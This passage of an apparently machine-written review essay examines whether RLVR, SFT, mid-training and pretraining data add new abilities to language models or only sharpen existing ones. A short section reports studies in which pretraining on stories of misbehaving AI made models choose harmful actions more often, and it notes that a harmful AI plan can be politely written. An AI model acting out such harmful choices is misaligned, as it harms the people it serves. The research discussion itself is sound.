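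Power sampling can fail on hard problems because it also strengthens wrong answers that the model already prefers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 81 times as likely as the right one, up from three times. A reward for correct answers instead makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. Power sampling also made more of the long AIME solutions end in repetition, so other settings might work better. But RLVR clearly does more here than strengthen the model's most likely answer, because the reward reinforces right answers that the base model seldom gives.

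### The case for new abilities

Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In their own experiment, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when they scored answers regardless of how the model marked them. The gain was therefore more than a change of format, but it could have come from new solutions or from more reliable use of old ones.

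*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The team ran three rounds of reinforcement learning on biomedical questions, starting from GLM 4.5 Air, a model that had already gone through post-training. They scored the agent's reports by how many of the required facts they contained, and the average score rose from 66 to 85. The best of two reports from the trained model scored higher, on average, than the best of 16 from the starting model. The difference was much larger than in the AIME experiment, where four attempts by the trained model (29.6%) fell short of 16 by the base model.

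However, a best score differs from a pass because the trained model can score higher even if the starting model found every fact across its 16 reports. This would happen if each of the starting model's reports left out a few different facts, while the trained model's reports were nearly complete. The test also had only 65 questions and stopped at 16 attempts. In the AIME experiment, the RLVR model was also still ahead at that point.

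The team also looked at the questions from a second benchmark that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. They had left these questions out of the training data, but the trained agent solved 37% of them at least once in 16 attempts. The starting model would have solved some of them with more attempts anyway. If its true success rate on each question was 3%, another 16 attempts would have solved 39% of them. A second set of attempts by the starting model would have shown how much of the improvement was luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rest of the results, since the agent became less reliable on only 6% of the questions that the starting model always solved.

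Reinforcement learning may also be more likely to produce new behaviour in search than in maths, because a search agent retrieves information that isn't in its parameters and can react to it over many steps. Yue and colleagues suggested that a lack of such interaction might be one reason RLVR didn't go beyond the base model in their tests.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR much earlier than usual, to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18% and also substantially raised its pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, RLVR still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the SFT stage causes sharpening, not reinforcement learning itself.

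SFT can't be the whole explanation, because the base models in the AIME and Minerva tests had no SFT before RLVR and still caught up with their trained versions. Those base models may have seen many written solutions during pretraining, which could have a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, too few to reveal a crossing at 128 or 256. On the harder MATH problems, RLVR helped less, and some runs on the earliest copies didn't improve at all; the 18% comes from the runs that worked.

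### Full solutions and component skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on two properties of the model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is whether the model ever produces a complete right answer within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is whether it can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to take. This gives three main cases:

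- If the model has both, reinforcement learning should make existing solutions more frequent.
- If it knows the steps but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning might teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed.
- If it lacks the steps as well, it needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 41725 gives 17254, and applying G to that gives 47254. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu prepared three small models differently with SFT, then trained them all with the same RLVR procedure, in which a program checked every step. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems for two of the three models.

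| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B before RLVR | After | Gemma-3-1B before RLVR | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3% | 37.6% | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

After separate training on F and G, both models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems. RLVR didn't help Qwen, because there were no correct answers to reward. Given 100 examples of combined problems, Qwen sometimes succeeded, and RLVR then raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45%.

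Gemma improved without any combined examples. It had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but after RLVR it solved 48% of them on the first attempt. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly 1 in 20,000 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

### How much of the disagreement this resolves

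Much of the difference between the studies comes from how often the model could already produce a complete correct solution before RLVR. Suppose RLVR raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 5%. The chance of at least one correct solution in 32 attempts (pass@32) rises from 15% to 81%, which looks like a new ability. But pass@1,024 was already 99% before training, so with that many attempts the same change looks like sharpening. The base models in the maths tests could already find many of the solutions within a few hundred attempts, while the early checkpoints in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* probably succeeded far less often. The same process can therefore raise pass@32 in one study and leave pass@256 unchanged in another.

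The importance of component skills is less certain. The models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples could barely perform G when asked for it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved greatly with RLVR. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills improves predictions over measuring full-solution support alone. Component skills are also harder to identify in ordinary maths or search.

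The framework also explained Gemma's result only in hindsight. Before RLVR, Gemma and Qwen looked identical on the test problems, and only Gemma's rare successes on the training problems distinguished them. To predict a run's result, a developer would have to sample answers to the training problems as often as the run will.

Support also doesn't explain why the trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's when k is large. A model that only became more reliable on problems it could already solve would keep its earlier pass@256. The fall seems to come from a loss of variety during training, which the mixture of base and trained tokens partly avoided. *KARL* does not report the starting model's score with several hundred attempts.

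### Can post-training exceed pretraining?

Some people conclude from the evidence for sharpening that post-training can't exceed what pretraining put into the model. Taken literally, this claim rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability. It is meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. Gemma's improvement after 9,600 failures shows that reinforcement learning can take a model well past what a large number of samples would reveal.

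Reinforcement learning on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones, because it uses the same parameters for both. Suppose a proof needs six steps and a model gets each one right 1% of the time, independently. It would find the complete proof about once in 10¹² attempts, too rarely for rewards to have any effect. But it could practise each step in shorter problems, where it would succeed often enough to learn. If practice raised its success rate to 90% per step, it would complete the whole proof 53% of the time. Each update would only have changed the probability of answers the model had already sampled, but the trained model could produce a proof that was practically impossible to obtain by sampling the base model.

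This is an idealised case, since real steps depend on each other and practice may not transfer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering problems this way because standard RLVR has nothing to reward on the problems that most need new reasoning. The order matters less if a model already occasionally solves the hard problems.

Post-training as a whole can clearly add abilities that the base model lacks, because it also includes imitation. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested. The solutions contained methods that the model might never have found by itself. When Bansal and colleagues used SFT with about 23 different solutions to each problem, pass@32 rose higher than it did with RLVR.

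### What carries over to RLHF

RLHF also rewards only answers that the policy writes, so it has little to learn from when good answers are extremely rare. Both methods also tend to make answers less varied. These similarities result from how reinforcement learning updates a model, regardless of where the reward comes from.

RLHF and reinforcement learning with automatic checks differ most in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes automatic checks, such as test results and proof validity, as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. A unit test can confirm that an unusual program works even if its author would struggle to explain it. A rater may reject the same program because it looks wrong, or accept a faulty one because it looks convincing. RLHF can reinforce a rare, correct solution only if the reward model scores it highly.

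Results from long RLVR runs are a poor guide to RLHF, because an accurate check remains accurate after thousands of steps, while long training against a reward model risks over-optimisation.

Base models can probably already do most of what developers want from RLHF. A prompt with three examples was enough to make some of them answer like assistants, so the probability that a base model gives a complete, suitable reply in ordinary conversation is high. This suggests that RLHF mostly makes existing behaviour more reliable, but the pass@k experiments can't confirm it, because conversational replies can't be graded automatically. A comparable test would have people pick the best of several hundred base-model answers and compare it with a single answer from the RLHF model.

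## What can fine-tuning do when pretraining held little of what is needed?

Reinforcement learning can build on rare successes, and SFT can demonstrate methods that a model would never find alone. It is hard to measure how much either can achieve when pretraining barely covered a task, because nobody knows exactly what trillions of tokens of web text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training text themselves.

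### How much exposure is enough

Their corpus consists of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. A typical problem gives the numbers of several kinds of school in three cities and asks how many high schools one of the cities has. The number of arithmetic operations, from 2 to 20, sets the difficulty. The same calculation can be about a film festival or animals in a zoo. The team pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of such problems, then trained them with RLVR. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

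In one experiment, nearly all the pretraining problems were about zoos and covered the full range of difficulty. The few school problems had only two operations each. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which half the problems were about schools, at every level of difficulty. When school problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve harder ones. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 was up to 60 points higher. The model had learned to do long calculations from the zoo problems, but needed some familiarity with the school setting before it could do them there.

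The 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In this experiment it was 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.002% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. We can't tell from the results whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The content of the examples matters too. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of difficulty, and the model became much better at school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

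Reinforcement learning also needs some problems from the new setting if pretraining included only the simplest ones. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning brought little improvement on school problems if they made up 1% or less of the problems it used. Increasing that share to 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points. Using only school problems in reinforcement learning didn't reduce performance on zoo problems.

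### The edge of competence

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, this base model solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of it with RLVR on about 200,000 problems each, drawn from different levels of difficulty.

On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. Pass@128 also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the model had trained on. When the training problems were much easier or much harder, the reward soon stopped rising.

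The team calls the useful range the model's "edge of competence". Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. If the model attempts each problem six times and succeeds 10% of the time, 47% of problems produce this mixture. The share is only 0.6% at a success rate of 0.1%, and 6% at a success rate of 99%. The team therefore recommends choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves when given many attempts, and choosing new ones as the model improves.

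Pretraining on harder problems moves this edge. The team varied the share of problems with 8 to 10 operations in pretraining and kept the reinforcement learning the same. A larger share always led to a better final model. But reinforcement learning added the most when these problems made up 20% of the pretraining text, raising pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore be a sign that pretraining left something out.

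These are tiny models trained on only one kind of arithmetic. The experiments are good evidence about cause and effect, because only the training data changed, but their percentages may not apply to a model trained on the web.

### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training can move a model to the edge of competence before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with reinforcement learning at equal compute. Their mid-training data consisted of worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, except for a fifth that was easier material to prevent forgetting.

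Ordinary training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10: 2 to generate the token, 2 to score it with the starting model for the KL penalty, and 6 for the update. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, reinforcement learning on one problem uses as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens. The true difference is larger because this estimate leaves out the inefficiency of generating text.

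The best division of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. Using 20% for reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, using 80% worked better, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. At larger budgets, however, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on these problems. Mid-training therefore saved compute here, but reinforcement learning could eventually make up for its absence because the model could already perform the individual operations.

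*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested mid-training on real models. Small Qwen models improved steadily with RLVR on maths, while Llama models given the same training gained little and tended to fall into long, repetitive answers. The researchers continued Llama's next-token training on 200 billion tokens rich in mathematics, then on 20 billion tokens with more written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama close to Qwen's results. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, point out that the added text was mostly maths, so it is unclear whether its amount, difficulty or subject caused the improvement.

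### Can extra fine-tuning catch up?

Akter and colleagues added reasoning data even earlier, during pretraining. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, including maths and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with reasoned answers. One of these three used the 1.2 million long solutions in OpenThoughts3, another used a much larger and more varied set with short answers, and the third used both. All four models then received SFT on the long solutions.

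| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | | 34.0 |
| Long solutions | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The scores fall from the first column to the second because the later tests were harder. Doubling the SFT raised the first model's score by 4 points but left it 3 points behind the weakest of the others and 17 behind the strongest. The gap remained after RLVR, when the model without early reasoning data scored 37.9 on eight benchmarks and the one with both sets scored 56.7.

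The size of the gap depends on the task. After SFT, the first model solved 81% of GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 93% for the strongest model, but only 8% of the harder AIME 2024 problems, compared with 42%.

The experiment is too small to establish the paper's conclusion that SFT can't fully replace early reasoning data. The SFT stage used 4.8 million samples. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, doubling it raised the amount of reasoning text from about 48 billion to 96 billion tokens, while the other models had seen 200 billion before SFT began. In science, the model given twice as much SFT caught up with the one pretrained on long solutions (40.7 against 40.0). The results show that doubling SFT doesn't fully make up for the missing data, but they don't show what ten times as much would do.

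Varied data was more useful in pretraining, and long, careful solutions in SFT. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on the long solutions and 31.5 after SFT on the large, varied set. Doubling the varied data in SFT hardly changed the average and lowered the maths score by 5 points. Keeping only the varied set's answers of more than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the set, raised the average by 10 points but made instruction following much worse.

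### Why SFT may favour small sets

In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of this pattern. In their simplified task, a transformer is given pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and must infer the weights. The pretraining data varies a lot in some directions of x and little in others, so post-training has to make up for the directions with little variation.

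Suppose the examples have variance s along one direction in pretraining and t in the new task. With long prompts, the pretrained model's relative error in that direction is about

1 − t/s

If s and t are both 1, the error is zero. If s is 0.1 and t is 1.1, the error is −10, so the model's estimate is far too large. The pretrained model does poorly on examples that vary along this direction, and training on those examples corrects the fault. Easy examples vary along directions the model already handles well. If SFT includes them with a different variance, the model partly relearns those directions from a limited sample and gets worse at them. In the paper's simulations, adding more SFT data therefore lowered the error at first and then raised it.

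SFT in this model corrects each step of the reasoning separately. Training on outcomes counts only the final estimate after k steps, whose error is

(1 − t/s)ᵏ

For k = 3, an error of −10 becomes −1,000, which makes the updates enormous and training unstable. An error of −0.1 becomes −0.001, which makes the updates tiny and progress slow. Outcome training is therefore best at improving what pretraining partly taught, and it needs many examples and steps. In a test with a 9.5-million-parameter transformer, the error after outcome training kept falling as the data grew, while the error after SFT eventually rose.

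The account explains why hard examples help and why irrelevant ones can do damage. The damage comes from interference with what the model already knows, so the account doesn't establish that SFT sets should be small. SFT on reasoning continued to improve scores up to 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples. The paper's argument for varied data also concerns pretraining. The paper's version of reinforcement learning includes no sampling, so it leaves out the problem of correct answers that the model never samples.

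### A language with almost no text

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The available material is a grammar of about 500 pages, a list of about 2,000 words and a few hundred translated sentences. It totals a few hundred thousand tokens, far below the 10 million that were not enough in the school experiment.

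The best model tested, with the material in its prompt, scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a measure of overlap with reference translations. A person who had learned from the same book scored 51.6 and 57.0. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples, not its explanations of grammar. Fine-tuning a small translation model on such examples worked about as well as giving a large model the book. That translation model had already learned from many other languages, so SFT had to supply only what was specific to Kalamang.

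Preference data can supply much less of the missing knowledge. Suppose a model knew 2,000 Kalamang words and their 2,000 English equivalents, but not which words matched. The correct matching contains about 19,000 bits, and each comparison provides at most one bit, so teaching it would take at least 19,000 perfect comparisons. A word list contains the full matching. Comparisons would also be useless until the model produced some correct translations for raters to prefer.

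Preferences about conduct transfer more easily between languages. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), Li, Yong and Bach trained a multilingual model with DPO on English comparisons only. The share of toxic continuations fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average across 17 languages. Transfer was stronger for languages whose sentences the model represented similarly to their English translations. All of these languages have more text available than Kalamang. A model that can't understand a request in a language is unlikely to recognise when to decline it, so a developer would do better to spend a limited budget on translated sentences before comparisons.

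### Teaching conduct during pretraining

Pretraining also gives a model examples of how people and fictional machines behave. Developers usually wait until post-training to correct bad behaviour, but some researchers have tried to prevent it earlier.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Despite the title, automatic classifiers and rules stood in for people. The researchers pretrained small models to avoid toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. The most successful method put a "good" or "bad" label before each piece of text, then started from the "good" label when the model was in use. An ordinary model learns the mixture

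p(text) = p(good) · p(text | good) + p(bad) · p(text | bad)

The labels let the model learn the text marked "good" separately from the rest. If 5% of the text is toxic and the classifier that assigns the labels misses a tenth of it, a model that learned the labelled text perfectly would still write toxic text about 0.5% of the time after the "good" label. In the experiments, labelling reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

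*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with other measures. The team filtered web text for harm, had a model rewrite harmful pages with context that explained the danger, and added examples of refusals and moral reasoning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general benchmarks. This drop reflects all the measures together, so it doesn't show which ones a developer could leave out.

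Pretraining text about AI also seems to affect how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of synthetic text about AI systems. Adding stories and discussions in which AI behaves badly made the models choose harmful actions more often. Adding text in which AI behaves well lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning can bring out characters a model learned about in pretraining.

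### Does toxic text help or harm?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic by default. But it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting the models' hidden states during text generation. With this adjustment, models pretrained on about 10% 4chan text were less toxic than those pretrained on none, and they lost less general ability.

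Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured models at different stages. All the studies that varied the amount of bad text found that more of it made an uncorrected model worse. The 4chan result was measured after a correction that depends on recognising toxicity. Korbak's labels and the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* also keep bad text in the corpus and help the model tell it apart from good text. On this reading, a model benefits from seeing bad conduct when something marks it as bad, either in the text or in a later correction.

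The findings on behaviour after post-training still conflict. Models pretrained on text about misbehaving AI ended up worse behaved than the others, which shouldn't have happened if exposure made every kind of bad behaviour easier to correct. The type of correction may explain the difference, since ordinary post-training doesn't target a particular internal representation. The type of behaviour may also explain it, because abuse is usually visible in the words, whereas a harmful plan by an AI can be politely written. Testing both kinds of correction on models trained on each kind of text would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the 4chan result is a reason not to filter out every toxic page, but it gives little support for adding stories about treacherous AI.

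### Rewarding useful thoughts during pretraining

The remedies so far change the text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, changed the objective instead. Before predicting a token from an ordinary document, the model writes a short chain of reasoning. Its reward is

log p(token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(token | text so far)

where p̄ is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the same model, which predicts without reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the example of a sentence about how plants make food. The model writes that this process relies on energy from the sun, so the next word is probably "sunlight". If the reasoning raises the probability of that word from 30% to 60%, the reward is 0.69. The method needs no human judgement and no answer key, and it works on any text.

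On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP with 170 million tokens of text raised the average across maths and science benchmarks from 34.2 to 43.4. With the same compute, ordinary next-token training processed 6 billion tokens, about 35 times as many, but reached only 38.0. RLP on plain web pages reached 42.1, so most of the gain didn't depend on carefully chosen reasoning data.

The reasoning takes a lot of compute. The model usually made 16 attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so training it to predict a single token could require generating as many as 32,768. To limit the compute, the team trained on only one randomly chosen token per document.

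The lead over other models shrank with later training, although the paper describes the gains as compounding. A 12-billion-parameter model was 18.5 points ahead after RLP and 2.8 points ahead after both versions had gone through the same SFT and RLVR. When the team averaged over several sampled answers, the RLP version was 2 points behind in science. Both base models had gone through extensive ordinary pretraining before RLP began, so the experiments don't show what RLP would do if used from the start of pretraining.

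### Which remedy is worth the cost?

The table's compute figures for three of these results are estimates, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The RLP estimate uses the equal-compute figure of 6 billion tokens.

| Remedy | Compute (FLOPs) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning data in pretraining, 8 billion parameters | 5 × 10²² | The same number of general tokens |
| *OctoThinker* mid-training, 3 billion parameters | 4 × 10²¹ | Qwen, whose pretraining data is undisclosed |
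| RLP, 1.7 billion parameters | 6 × 10¹⁹ | Next-token training with equal compute |

The first figure overstates the cost for a developer who is pretraining a model anyway, because they can replace general text with reasoning data at no extra training cost and pay only to produce the data. Akter and colleagues found large gains that lasted through RLVR, which makes this the best-supported choice for a new model. Applying it to a finished base model would mean repeating pretraining.

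When pretraining held little of what is needed, mid-training is the more practical option. Both the arithmetic experiments and the less clear-cut evidence from real models indicate that it prepares a model for reinforcement learning. RLP has the fairest compute comparison but the weakest evidence of a lasting benefit. It also rewards a model for making better use of knowledge it already has, so it is less suited to adding missing knowledge.

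Developers can use synthetic text in pretraining or mid-training. It is the most flexible way to add examples of conduct, because a model can write about situations that people rarely describe. But some model must already have learned the material. No available model could write Kalamang reliably, so a developer would first have to pay its speakers to write or record more of it.
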